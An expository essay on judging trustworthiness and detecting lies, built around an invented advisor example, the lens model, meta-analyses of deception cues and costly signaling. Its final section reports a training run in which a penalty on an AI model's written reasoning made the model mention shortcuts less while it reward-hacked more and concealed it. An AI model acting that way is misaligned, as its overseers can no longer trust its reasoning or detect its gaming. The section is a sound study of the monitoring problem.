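Ruth can learn more from one costly act of honesty than from pleasant lunches, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that 70 of 100 advisors are honest, and that 98 percent of the honest ones and 97 percent of the dishonest ones are pleasant at lunch with a client. After Ruth has one pleasant lunch with an advisor, the chance that he is honest is still about 70 percent. After ten it would be 72 percent, even if each lunch counted as independent evidence.

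Now suppose that each advisor discovers a $900 overcharge that would have paid him a share, as Doyle did. Ninety percent of the honest ones report it, and 20 percent of the dishonest ones do, perhaps because they fear an audit. That makes 63 honest and 6 dishonest advisors who report it, so an advisor who does so is honest with a probability of

63 / (63 + 6) = 91 percent

Of the 31 who keep quiet, only 7 are honest, or 23 percent.

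A temptation is most useful for judging people when some would give in to it and others wouldn't, so a larger temptation isn't always more informative. If the overcharge were so large that almost every advisor would hide it, hiding it would show little about any one of them, though reporting it would be remarkable. If the overcharge were 50 cents, nearly everyone would report it, so reporting it would show little.

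Levine and colleagues' results add another condition, that somebody must be relying on the target. Guilt-prone people stood out when a partner was vulnerable but not when the partner had little to lose. Ruth would therefore learn little from how Keller bargains with a rival firm, even over a large sum, because nobody expects him to look after the rival's interests.

The prisoner's dilemma experiments partly fit this account. Students who knew a game was coming and planned to defect had to decide what to tell the others, so honest and dishonest players had reason to talk differently. Both could chat about their courses when they were only making small talk. To separate this explanation from the effect of choosing before guessing, researchers would have to vary both whether students know about the game while they talk and whether they choose before they guess, in the same experiment.

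### Conduct that nobody sees

The best cues on this account are also the hardest to get. Ruth would learn a good deal about Keller by seeing what he does after breaking a photocopier in an empty office. But if she were there to see it, he would probably report the damage whatever his character, so she would learn little. Being watched can change what people do, and Sparks and colleagues cite research in which even pictures of eyes made players more cooperative. Making a cue more available can therefore make it less relevant, which describing the model as four separate steps tends to obscure.

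Suppose a person's private conduct is revealing nine times in ten, but a client sees it only one time in ten. Suppose also that behavior at lunch is revealing one time in ten, and a client sees it nine times in ten. Multiplying relevance by availability gives .09 for both, so the two cues are equally useful to the average client. But the few clients who do see private conduct learn much more than anyone does from lunch, so it makes sense to look for them.

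Cues to trustworthiness exist because someone else usually sees how a person behaves. The client whom Doyle's firm overcharged knows that Doyle reported it, and Doyle's assistant may know too. Ruth can also create a temptation by giving Keller $5,000 to invest before trusting him with the full $80,000. If he overcharges her on the small account, she learns a lot and loses little. If he treats her well, she learns less, because a patient cheat would also behave well until he had the rest of the money. She would do better to talk to former clients whom Keller still owed a refund when they left, since he had little to gain from pleasing them.

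## Lie detection and the arithmetic of lost accuracy

Keller tells Ruth that commissions have never influenced his advice, and she has to decide whether to believe him. Spotting a lie is narrower than judging trustworthiness because Ruth has only one statement to assess. Researchers have measured both what liars do and what judges respond to, so they can estimate how much accuracy judges lose on each side of Brunswik's lens.

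In a typical experiment, researchers tell some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth, perhaps about their opinions or something they have just done. Other people judge whether each statement is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged strangers without training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Police officers and others who assess honesty for a living did no better, and individuals barely differ in this skill.

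The judges recognized 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the data with this in mind. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and judges perform at the same rates. They would catch 47 of the lies but also call 351 of the 900 true statements lies, so only about 12 percent of their accusations would be correct. As with predicting cooperation, a simple rule would do better. Someone who believed every statement would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for these judges.

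### Wrong cues or weak cues?

One of two common explanations for the poor results is that judges use the wrong cues. In a survey covering 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact, but liars don't do this noticeably more than other people. If this explanation is right, judges fail at Funder's utilization step and would improve if they learned what to look for.

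The other explanation is that hardly any good cues exist, which would be a failure of relevance. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues to lying, from fidgeting to the number of details in a story. Most had little or no connection with lying. Across 88 of these cues, the median difference between liars and truth tellers was a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlapped by 96 percent. If Ruth used such a cue to tell one liar from one truth teller, she would be right about 53 percent of the time.

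Both explanations could be partly right. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) estimated how much each contributes, using an equation that separates the cues' effect on accuracy from the judge's.

### The lens model equation

Suppose a researcher records 200 statements, half of them lies, and scores each one for detail, vocal pitch and eye contact. She then fits two formulas to these scores. One predicts which statements are lies, and the other predicts how deceptive judges will think each statement is. This gives her three correlations:

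- **Predictability of lying (R₁)** is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the actual lies. It is high if the cues reveal a lot.
- **Predictability of judgments (R₂)** is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the judges' actual opinions. It is high if judges respond to these cues consistently.
- **The matching index (G)** is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if judges give the cues the same relative weights as the best formula for detecting lies.

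If nothing else connects lying with the judgments, accuracy is the product of the three:

accuracy = R₁ × R₂ × G

We can see why by scaling lying and judgments to a standard deviation of 1, which makes their correlation equal to their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Each statement's score for lying is the first formula's prediction plus an error, and its score for perceived deception is the second formula's prediction plus another error. Least squares, the usual method for fitting such formulas, leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the cues and therefore with both sets of predictions. The covariance between lying and judgments is thus the covariance between the two sets of predictions plus the covariance between the two sets of errors.

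The covariance of the predictions is their correlation, G, times their two standard deviations. Those standard deviations are R₁ and R₂, since a formula that explains little produces predictions that hardly vary. This gives the product above. The errors have standard deviations of √(1 − R₁²) and √(1 − R₂²), so if C is the correlation between them, the full equation is

accuracy = (R₁ × R₂ × G) + (C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²))

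Hartwig and Bond drop the second part, the error term, by assuming C is zero. C would be positive if, for example, liars tended to give a forced laugh that the researcher had not scored, and judges became suspicious when they heard it.

The invented clients relied on confident speech and ignored upheld complaints, so their weights matched the cues' validity poorly. In that example R₁ is .40 and R₂ is .56, but G is only .21. When the clients swap the weights they give the two cues, G rises to almost 1. If the wrong-cue explanation were right, G should also be low in lie detection.

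### Where the accuracy goes

Hartwig and Bond took the accuracy of lie detection, .21, from Bond and DePaulo's data. They estimated R₁ from 59 groups of speakers and R₂ from 30, and solved the equation for G:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Matching is nearly perfect, and the number for the cues is the smallest of the three. The table shows how accuracy would change if one part improved while the others stayed the same. The last column assumes equal numbers of lies and truths and bell-shaped scores.

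| Change | Accuracy | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | .36 × .63 × .93 = .21 | 59 |
| Judges weight the cues perfectly | .36 × .63 × 1 = .23 | 59 |
| Judges respond to the cues with perfect consistency | .36 × 1 × .93 = .33 | 64 |
| Judges do both | .36 × 1 × 1 = .36 | 65 |
| The same judges have much better cues | .80 × .63 × .93 = .47 | 70 |

A perfect judge of these cues could therefore do no better than .36, while ordinary judges would reach .47 if the cues predicted lying at .80. That level is realistic for other subjects. Karelaia and Hogarth summarized 249 lens model studies of judgments about things other than lying, and found that cues predicted the truth at an average of .80 and that average accuracy was .56. The average matching index was also .80, lower than the .93 for lies. People therefore seem to be unusually good at weighting the cues to lying, but they still do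 badly because the cues are so poor.

The first row gives 59 correct verdicts, but real judges average 54 percent, which amounts to a correlation of only about .08 with the truth. The first row's figure is probably higher partly because many of the studies combined the opinions of a group, which cancels individual quirks, as averaging does with ratings of faces. In the median study that Hartwig and Bond used for cues to judgments, 88 people judged 16 speakers. Ruth judges alone, so her opinions are probably less consistent than .63 implies.

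### Detail, eye contact and seeming competent

Hartwig and Bond also compared the cues one at a time. In the table, a negative number means that liars, or people judges think are lying, show less of the cue.

| Cue | Correlation with lying (validity) | Correlation with judgments of lying (utilization) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |
| Seeming ambivalent | .19 | .49 |
| Plausibility of the story | −.11 | −.47 |
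| Pleasant face | −.05 | −.44 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Seeming competent | −.02 | −.59 |

Detail is a fairly good cue, and judges use it. Seeming competent affects judgments more than any other cue in the table but is almost unrelated to telling the truth, though the validity figure comes from only 90 speakers. So when Doyle says she has to look something up, a client may suspect her of hiding something as well as of not knowing her job.

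Despite such cases, judges tend to rely more on the cues that are more valid. Across 57 cues, validity and utilization correlated .59. The correlation rose to .72 when Hartwig and Bond used only studies that had measured both in the same speakers. Judges did not significantly mistake any sign of honesty for a sign of lying.

Utilization coefficients were on average 2.8 times as large as validity coefficients. A perfect judge would show a similar pattern, because her judgments would depend entirely on the cues, whereas lying is only loosely connected with them. With a predictability of .36, each of her utilization coefficients would be 1/.36, or 2.8, times the validity coefficient. For detail, that would be −.56, compared with −.37 for real judges. The larger coefficients therefore don't show that judges exaggerate the importance of every cue, since a large utilization coefficient is a mistake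 only if it is large relative to those for better cues.

### What people say they look for

People around the world say that liars avoid eye contact, yet eye contact correlates only −.15 with their judgments of deception. The median absolute correlation across the cues in Hartwig and Bond's analysis is .25. Gaze aversion, which some researchers score separately, correlates .28 but is still weaker than 30 other cues. People also often mention fidgeting but seem to use it little.

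Hartwig and Bond argue that people form impressions partly automatically and can't observe themselves doing it. When a researcher asks how they spot liars, they answer with a theory about how they expect liars to behave. Bond and DePaulo describe this theory as a double standard. People see their own lies as minor and practical but other people's as wicked, so they imagine that a liar must be ashamed and afraid of discovery, though most everyday liars feel little shame or fear.

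The stereotype may still harm honest people who are anxious. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. If Doyle is nervous because she badly needs a new client, Ruth may mistake that nervousness for guilt.

Theories of testimony are about when we are justified in believing what others tell us. In *Deception detection research*, the philosopher Peter Graham argues that several prominent theories rely on the popular idea that liars give themselves away, which the experiments have refuted. If so, Ruth can't justify believing Keller on the grounds that she watched him closely and saw no sign of a lie.

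The gap between what people say and what they do has other possible explanations. Someone who says that liars look away may be thinking of a husband hiding an affair, while the experiments mostly involve students telling unimportant lies. Utilization coefficients are also correlations, so they don't prove that judges used a cue. Judges who believe detailed stories may be responding to how fluently people tell them. The best way to settle this is to vary a cue deliberately, but experimenters had done so in only 56 of the 153 groups of speakers that Hartwig and Bond analyzed.

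### How firm is the matching index?

No study in the analysis had measured G directly. Hartwig and Bond inferred it by dividing .21 by the product of the two predictabilities, .36 and .63. These three averages come from different collections of studies, and small errors in them can change G considerably. If both predictabilities were .02 lower, G would be 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation. If both were at the upper ends of their margins of error, G would be .85.

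The estimate also depends on leaving out the error term. Karelaia and Hogarth's work on other judgments suggests that C is probably between .02 and .06. If it is .06 for lie detection too, the error term accounts for about .044 of the .21. That leaves .166 for the product, so

G = .166 / (.36 × .63) = .73

With C at .02, G would be .86. Hartwig and Bond report this range in a footnote. If G were .73, learning to weight the cues perfectly would raise judges' accuracy from .21 to about .27. That gain is larger than the original estimate allows, but far smaller than the gain from much better cues.

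A positive C also means that .36 is the upper limit only for a judge who uses the cues that researchers scored, in a formula that adds them up. A judge who noticed the forced laugh could do better.

Another difficulty is that several of the strongest cues are impressions, such as seeming competent or ambivalent, rather than specific behaviors. Researchers score these cues by having people watch a speaker and rate, for example, how competent he seems. Someone who dislikes the speaker may rate him both incompetent and dishonest, and the correlation between the two ratings would then reflect the dislike. Hartwig and Bond knew of no study that had broken such impressions down into the behaviors behind them. Without that, it is hard to give Ruth useful advice, because she could be told to watch for ambivalence and still not know what an ambivalent advisor does.

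### How weak are the cues?

In a later meta-analysis, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) found that cues predict lying somewhat better than they had estimated. Across 144 groups of speakers, combinations of cues correlated .52 with lying. This figure is too high for practical use because researchers fitted each formula for combining cues to statements they already knew to be true or false, so the formulas partly fit chance features of those samples. Hartwig and Bond calculated that the same formulas would correlate .42 with lying in new statements, equivalent to 68 percent correct. Replacing .36 with .42 in the 2011 equation gives a G of .79.

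Hartwig and Bond found no sign that serious lies are easier to detect, though critics of laboratory research often say they are because a frightened liar leaks more emotion. Predictability was .55 for speakers with a strong motive to be believed, most of whom were lying or telling the truth about a crime, and .54 for those with no special motive. Truth tellers in a police interview are also desperate to be believed, so pressure may change everyone's behavior in the same way. However, only 16 of the groups had highly motivated speakers, and serious lies may have different cues even if they are equally easy to detect.

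In his 2019 critique, *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Timothy Luke raises the possibility that the published figures are much too high. His computer simulations showed that small studies and selective publication could greatly inflate the apparent strength of cues. Suppose that liars and truth tellers really differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on some cue, and that many researchers each compare 30 liars with 30 truth tellers. With samples this small, a difference must reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Only about one study in twenty would find such a difference in the right direction. If journals published only those studies, the cue would appear at least five times as strong as it is.

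Hartwig and Bond's 2014 data offer some reassurance about publication bias, since lying was as predictable in the unpublished studies as in the published ones. But unpublished studies can also report their results selectively. Timothy Levine, a deception researcher, describes research on cues as full of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant) and of formulas fitted too closely to the data they were built on. He says researchers have seldom tested these formulas on new data.

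Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" could together identify deceptive public appeals, some by murderers, with 90 percent accuracy. But the same signs failed when ten Brinke recently applied them to new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. Researchers who repeated a study of ferry passengers also could not confirm that people telling the truth about their travel plans mention more specific times, although the second study was rather small.

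If Luke is right, the weak-cue explanation becomes stronger, but the 2011 equation no longer produces the reported accuracy of .21. If the true predictability of lying were .20, for example, accuracy would be only .20 × .63, or .13, even with perfect matching. Either judges use signs that researchers haven't scored, or the .21 is inflated too.

Detail has held up better than most cues. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites it as the most informative of the commonly studied verbal cues. Levine, who has doubts about the other cues, also calls it probably the best documented.

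### Can a simple rule help?

*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged lies and truths by a single good cue. Telling judges which cue to use helped them, which it shouldn't have done much if they already weighted the cues well. Some of the studies used alibis from students. Half the students had walked around campus and described what they did, while the others had pretended to steal an exam and then invented a harmless account of the same period. One group of judges rated how truthful each alibi was, using any cues they liked. Other groups rated only how detailed it was, or only how easily someone could verify it.

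The researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi and chose the cutoff that best separated lies from truths in one study. When they applied this cutoff to the other study, they classified 50 to 52 percent of the alibis correctly using the free judgments and 65 to 70 percent using the single-cue ratings. In a separate study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and believed anyone whose account scored at least 6 out of 10 for detail. They were right 79 percent of the time. The choice of cue mattered, since ratings of gaze aversion barely distinguished liars from truth tellers.

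These results are hard to reconcile with a G of .93. One possible reason is that the statements contained unusually good cues. When trained coders counted verifiable details in the alibis, truthful ones scored .69 standard deviations higher, and in a set of interview transcripts the difference in detail was .96. These differences are equivalent to correlations of about .33 and .43, compared with an average of .20 for detail in Hartwig and Bond's table. A judge whose habits suit average lies would give detail too little weight here. The rule may also have made people more consistent, which would raise R₂ without changing matching. On the 2011 figures, perfect consistency would raise accuracy from .21 to .33, and perfect matching only to .23.

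The advantage of one cue over several is less certain. In their last two studies, Verschuere and colleagues compared people who rated only detail with people who rated detail and three other cues. The single-cue groups were right 59 and 66 percent of the time, and the multiple-cue groups 54 and 59 percent. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the comparison with 549 people in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*. Judges who had one cue and an explicit rule for turning its score into a verdict were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those with several cues and 62 percent for those with one cue but no explicit rule. Having a rule therefore seems to matter at least as much as using a single cue, as we would expect if inconsistency is the judge's main problem.

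A rule like this could also stop working once liars know about it. The researchers had told their volunteers to lie, and little was at stake. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that people telling more serious lies might add details to sound credible.

Other kinds of training have had modest effects. Across 30 experiments with control groups, training improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. It helped people recognize lies but hardly helped them recognize truths. Training on the content of statements worked better than training on body language. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which people trained in made-up cues also improved slightly, perhaps because the training made them try harder. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) report in *I Told You So!* that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues are better at recognizing truths but not lies, so knowing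 the right cues may not be enough.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government spent about $900 million on a program that trained airport staff to screen passengers for 92 behavioral cues. Under the lens model equation, adding dozens of weak cues does little to raise R₁, and it gives busy staff more ways to be inconsistent.

### Asking questions that separate liars from truth tellers

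In Funder's terms, R₁ mainly measures relevance. Availability is nearly complete in these experiments because judges usually see or read the same material that researchers score. Both R₂ and G combine detection and utilization, which correlations alone can't separate.

Since relevance is the weakest step, Hartwig and Bond recommend making liars and truth tellers behave more differently, for example through better interviews. In a 2005 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, every suspect had touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. Some interviewers began by saying that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase. Liars and truth tellers then gave equally plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something else, and judges couldn't tell them apart. Other interviewers asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase, without mentioning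 the fingerprints. The truth tellers had no reason to deny it, but many liars said they had never been near it, which the interviewers knew was false.

Another method makes lying harder. Inventing a story while keeping it consistent takes effort, so in a 2008 study Vrij and colleagues asked suspects to tell their stories in reverse order. The extra work produced clearer differences between liars and truth tellers, and judges became more accurate. Interviewers can also use memory techniques designed for witnesses, which help truth tellers recall more, while liars have to invent more or stay vague.

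The average gains from this kind of interviewing are smaller than the best examples suggest. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put accuracy at 60 percent for methods that increase mental effort, ask unexpected questions or encourage people to say more. Correcting for publication bias lowered the figure to 55 percent, about the same as for untrained judges watching ordinary statements. That estimate doesn't cover holding back evidence, which differs in that the interviewer can check the answer against a fact. The equation shows that better cues would help more than better weighting, but interviewers still have to find questions that reliably produce them.

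Checking facts is also how people usually discover lies outside the laboratory. Hee Sun Park and colleagues reported in 2002 that people mostly rely on information from other sources, such as a witness, a document or a later confession, and seldom on the liar's manner. Most experiments give judges no way to get such information, so the 54 percent measures how well people do with only the statement itself.

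Ruth can use the same approach with Keller. His contract discloses the bonus on page 14, so she should read it before they meet. If she begins by mentioning the bonus, an honest advisor and a dishonest one will both have a reassuring explanation ready. She would do better to ask whether his firm pays him more for recommending some funds than others, without revealing what she knows. An honest advisor would probably tell her about the bonus. If Keller denies it, she has caught him in a lie without interpreting his face or voice. If he admits it, she learns less, because he may have guessed she has read the contract.

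## Cues that can be faked

Keller can gain by being misjudged, unlike an extravert at a party. He wins a client if Ruth thinks he is honest, so he has a reason to find out which cues she looks for and fake them. Eye contact doesn't correlate with lying, perhaps because liars have heard that people expect them to look away and have learned to hold their victims' gaze. It's also possible that the two were never correlated.

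### How a cue loses its value

The argument that this happens to cues in general goes as follows:

1. An untrustworthy target gains when judges believe he is trustworthy.
2. Judges form that belief from cues they can observe.
3. If a cue costs an untrustworthy target no more than it costs a trustworthy one, he will display it once judges reward it.
4. The more untrustworthy targets display a cue, the less it distinguishes them from trustworthy ones.
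5. Therefore, a cheap cue loses validity once judges rely on it.

Suppose 70 of 100 advisors are honest, and clients pay no attention to whether an advisor has a framed code of ethics on the wall. Half of the honest advisors hang one, and so do 3 of the 30 dishonest ones. An advisor with a frame is then honest 92 percent of the time (35 out of 38), and the frame correlates .38 with honesty. A consumer magazine notices this and tells its readers to look for the frame, which is correct advice when it is published. Advisors respond, and a year later 63 of the honest ones and 27 of the dishonest ones have a frame. Now 70 percent of the advisors with frames are honest, the same as among all advisors, so the correlation is zero.

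Funder's four steps run in one direction, from target to judge. But in this example, the judges' interpretation of a cue changes what targets do, so successful utilization reduces the cue's relevance. A high matching index may not last, because cheats have the most reason to fake the best cues when judges give those cues the most weight.

If clients realize that the frames mean nothing and stop rewarding them, dishonest advisors have no reason to buy more. The cue may then settle at a level where it is still slightly informative, with some clients using it and some cheats faking it.

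### Can Ruth trust the signs?

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta put this problem at the center of their theory of trust. The qualities that would make Keller worth trusting, such as a conscience or concern for his clients, are hidden. Bacharach and Gambetta called such qualities *krypta*, and the signs that Ruth can observe *manifesta*. Because Ruth can judge Keller only by these signs, she must also decide whether to trust the signs themselves. A calm, frank manner may come from a clear conscience or from a mimic who lacks one.

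A person's name is also a cue that others can copy. Doyle's good record helps Ruth only if Ruth is really dealing with Doyle. A swindler can benefit from Doyle's three years of good conduct just by putting her name and license number on his own website.

Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that some animal signals are reliable because they are a handicap. A peacock's tail, for example, would be too great a burden for a weak bird. Chandrasekharan combined Zahavi's principle with Bacharach and Gambetta's account in a model of trust between software agents.

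### Costs that differ

A costly signal is a cue that is harder or more expensive for an untrustworthy target to produce than for a trustworthy one. Suppose Ruth's account is worth $5,000 to whichever advisor wins it, and she will only hire one who has an outside accountant check his clients' accounts every year and mail the clients the results. The accountant charges $2,000, which is all the audit costs an honest advisor. A dishonest advisor would also lose $6,000 in overcharges that the accountant would catch, so the audit would cost him $8,000, more than Ruth's account is worth. An expensive framed code of ethics might also cost $2,000, but both advisors would pay the same price, so it wouldn't help Ruth tell them apart.

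| Sign that Ruth requires | Honest advisor's gain | Dishonest advisor's gain | Who displays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 | Only honest advisors |
| Framed code | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Everyone |

The audit separates honest advisors from dishonest ones because it costs an honest advisor less than the reward and a dishonest one more. A high cost alone isn't enough. If a marble lobby costs every advisor $4,000, both types still gain $1,000 by building one, so Ruth can't use it to tell them apart.

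The audit also stops working if the reward is large enough. If Ruth's account were worth $9,000, a dishonest advisor would gain $1,000 even after paying for the audit. So a sign that is good enough for a $5,000 account may not be good enough for an $80,000 one.

Faking a cue also costs some dishonest people less than others. If 10 of the 30 dishonest advisors have a cousin who will sign a false audit for $2,000, then 80 advisors will have audits, and 70 of them will be honest. An audit still raises the chance that an advisor is honest from 70 percent to about 88 percent.

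### An avatar anyone can make

Many websites let users design a cartoon avatar to represent themselves. An avatar's face is much easier to change than one's own. In *Consensus and (lack of) accuracy in perceptions of avatar trustworthiness*, Machneva, Evans and Stavrova (2021) tested whether people can judge how trustworthy an avatar's creator is from the avatar's appearance.

The researchers had Americans play a trust game online. The first player could keep 25 points or send them to the second player, which doubled them to 50, and the second player chose how many of the 50 to return. Everyone then made an avatar on a website with 14 adjustable features, such as face shape and eyebrow position, taking a little under four minutes on average. The researchers used 360 of these avatars and showed 60 to each of 315 Dutch students, who decided whether to send points to each creator and then rated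 how trustworthy each avatar looked.

The students largely agreed with one another. Differences between avatars accounted for 26 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 15 to 25 percent in studies of real faces. When a student rated an avatar one standard deviation higher, the odds that she trusted its creator were 3.2 times as high. But an avatar's average rating was essentially unrelated to how much its creator had returned (r = −.01). With 360 avatars, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −.11 to .09, which excludes the correlation of .14 that Foo and colleagues found for real faces.

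The students would have earned more points by ignoring the avatars and sending points every time. Creators returned 34.6 points on average, while a student who sent nothing kept 25. The students sent points 57 percent of the time, so they averaged about 30.5 points per decision.

Raters trusted women's avatars more than men's, although women had not returned noticeably more than men. Older creators returned more (*r* = .20), but the ratings were unrelated to the creators' age, perhaps because age hardly shows in a cartoon face. If so, the avatars made a relevant cue unavailable.

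Machneva and colleagues attribute the lack of accuracy to the fact that anyone can easily make a trustworthy-looking avatar, which makes appearance what game theorists call cheap talk. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that mimicry was responsible. The researchers asked people to make avatars that represented themselves, not ones that strangers would trust, and most creators said the result resembled them. Honest and dishonest people may make similar avatars even when neither group is trying to fool anyone. A better test would start with a cue that has some validity, pay half of the creators for each person who trusts them, and see whether the cue becomes less valid in that half.

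### Paying to punish

*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that gave people a reason to fake a cue, namely willingness to pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly.

Their theory is that trustworthy people usually lose less by punishing wrongdoers. The incentives to be trustworthy, such as favors from grateful people or rewards from a boss who wants cooperation, also tend to reward those who protect others. Trustworthy people also have more partners, who may shield them from revenge.

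Punishing can be a useful cue to trustworthiness even if it requires little sacrifice from some exploitative people and a lot from some trustworthy ones. Suppose there are 100 trustworthy people and 200 exploitative ones, and a judge gains as much from choosing a trustworthy partner as she loses from choosing an exploitative one. Punishing requires little sacrifice from 40 of the trustworthy people and 20 of the exploitative ones, and only they do it. Two-thirds of the punishers are then trustworthy, so the judge should accept them. She should reject the rest, since only a quarter of them are trustworthy.

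Now suppose people can also make a sacrifice to help others, and that this sacrifice is small for 80 of the trustworthy people and 20 of the exploitative ones. If the sacrifices required to punish and to help are independent within each group, punishing will take a small sacrifice and helping a large one for 8 trustworthy and 18 exploitative people. Someone who punishes but doesn't help therefore has only a 31 percent chance of being trustworthy, and the judge should reject her. Jordan and colleagues accordingly predicted that punishment would be a weaker signal when people could also help.

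One study tested this in an online game with about 1,200 pairs of players. In the first stage, one member of each pair, the signaller, had a chance to pay to punish a selfish stranger, to share money with a stranger, or both. The other member, the chooser, then played a trust game with the signaller and could send different amounts depending on what the signaller had done. Signallers knew this when they acted, so untrustworthy ones had a motive to punish or share just to look trustworthy.

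| Signal | Signallers who used it | Extra money choosers sent them | Extra money they returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing, when they couldn't help | 41% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punishing, when they could also help | 30% | 4 points | −0.3 points |
| Helping, when they couldn't punish | 81% | 39 points | 25 points |
| Helping, when they could also punish | 82% | 37 points | 22 points |

The last two columns compare people who used the signal with people who didn't, in percentage points. Helping and punishing both remained valid signals even though signallers knew that choosers would respond to them, but punishing stopped predicting trustworthiness when people could also help. Choosers weighted the cues roughly by their validity, as judges did in lie detection, although they still gave punishers slightly more money in that case.

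Fear of retaliation probably does not explain why choosers rewarded punishers. In the trust game, the chooser has already sent her money by the time the signaller responds, so fear would be a poor reason to send more. Jordan and colleagues also ran an experiment with an ultimatum game, in which the signaller could reject a low offer and leave both players with nothing. Fear should matter more there, yet choosers offered punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers.

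The experiments don't confirm every part of the theory. The researchers relied on players' existing habits rather than varying what it cost different people to punish or help. The online experiments also involved far less money than an advisor can gain from a large account.

Ruth should also check whether people lose anything by punishing someone else. If Keller tells her that a rival advisor is a crook, he loses nothing and may gain a client. If Doyle reports a colleague at her own firm and loses a bonus over it, Ruth has better evidence that Doyle is trustworthy.

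How someone decides to help can also be a signal. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) report in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* that people who cooperate without first considering what they would have to give up seem more trustworthy to others, and are in fact more trustworthy. People are also more likely to cooperate this way when others can see how they decide. Agreeing to help before knowing how much it will demand is risky for someone who would back out if it demanded a lot, which may be why the cue is informative. If Ruth asks for help with a dispute at the tax office, she might notice whether an advisor says yes before asking how many hours it will take.

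### Promises with a way out

A promise costs nothing to make, so on the simplest version of the theory it should be worthless. The British television show *Golden Balls* provides a test with large sums at stake. At the end of each episode, two contestants talk and then each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000, according to van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*

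*Malleable Lies* (2019), by Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, analyzes what the contestants told each other beforehand. Earlier researchers had usually sorted statements into promises and everything else. Turmunkh and colleagues instead sorted them by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. The statements in this table are invented examples.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
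|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "I will split." | "I will split if you will." |
| **Implicit** | "Splitting is the right thing to do." | "If we both split, we both go home happy." |

A contestant who says "I will split" and then steals has plainly lied. After any of the other three statements, he can steal and still tell himself that he said nothing false. Turmunkh and colleagues expected people who planned to steal to prefer these three statements, because most people dislike lying. As they predicted, contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to split.

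This fits costly signaling theory if discomfort counts as a cost, because making an explicit promise causes guilt only in someone who plans to break it. Shame may also matter, since a contestant who breaks an explicit promise does so on national television. The study compares what different kinds of speakers chose to say, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone had to make an explicit promise.

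An explicit statement of bad intentions can also mislead. Brams and Mor (2019), in *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"*, analyze an episode in which a contestant insisted that he would steal and share the money afterward. His opponent could then gain nothing by stealing, so he chose to split. The first contestant had also chosen to split, so he had lied about stealing but could be relied on to share the money.

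Keller said explicitly and unconditionally that commissions have never influenced his advice, which counts slightly in his favor. If he had said that his firm believes in putting clients first, he would have said nothing about his own conduct. If Ruth asks a direct question and gets a general answer like that, she should ask again.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A cue can also lose validity when nobody sets out to deceive. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that only produces the answers the tests check for.

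*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

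If those features fairly measure how often the model took shortcuts, it took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. It left about 11 of the original 100 unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126. The model would then have been cheating more by the end, but a developer who went by the vocabulary alone would have thought it was cheating less than half as much as before.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it is only one comparison. The change could have happened without any intent to hide, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut scored better than reasoning that did. Training that rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users could distort other cues in the same way.

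A model's control over its reasoning may affect how easily this happens. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. To keep the reasoning useful as evidence, Google avoids penalizing it. The developers can still read it, but they don't use it to grade the model.

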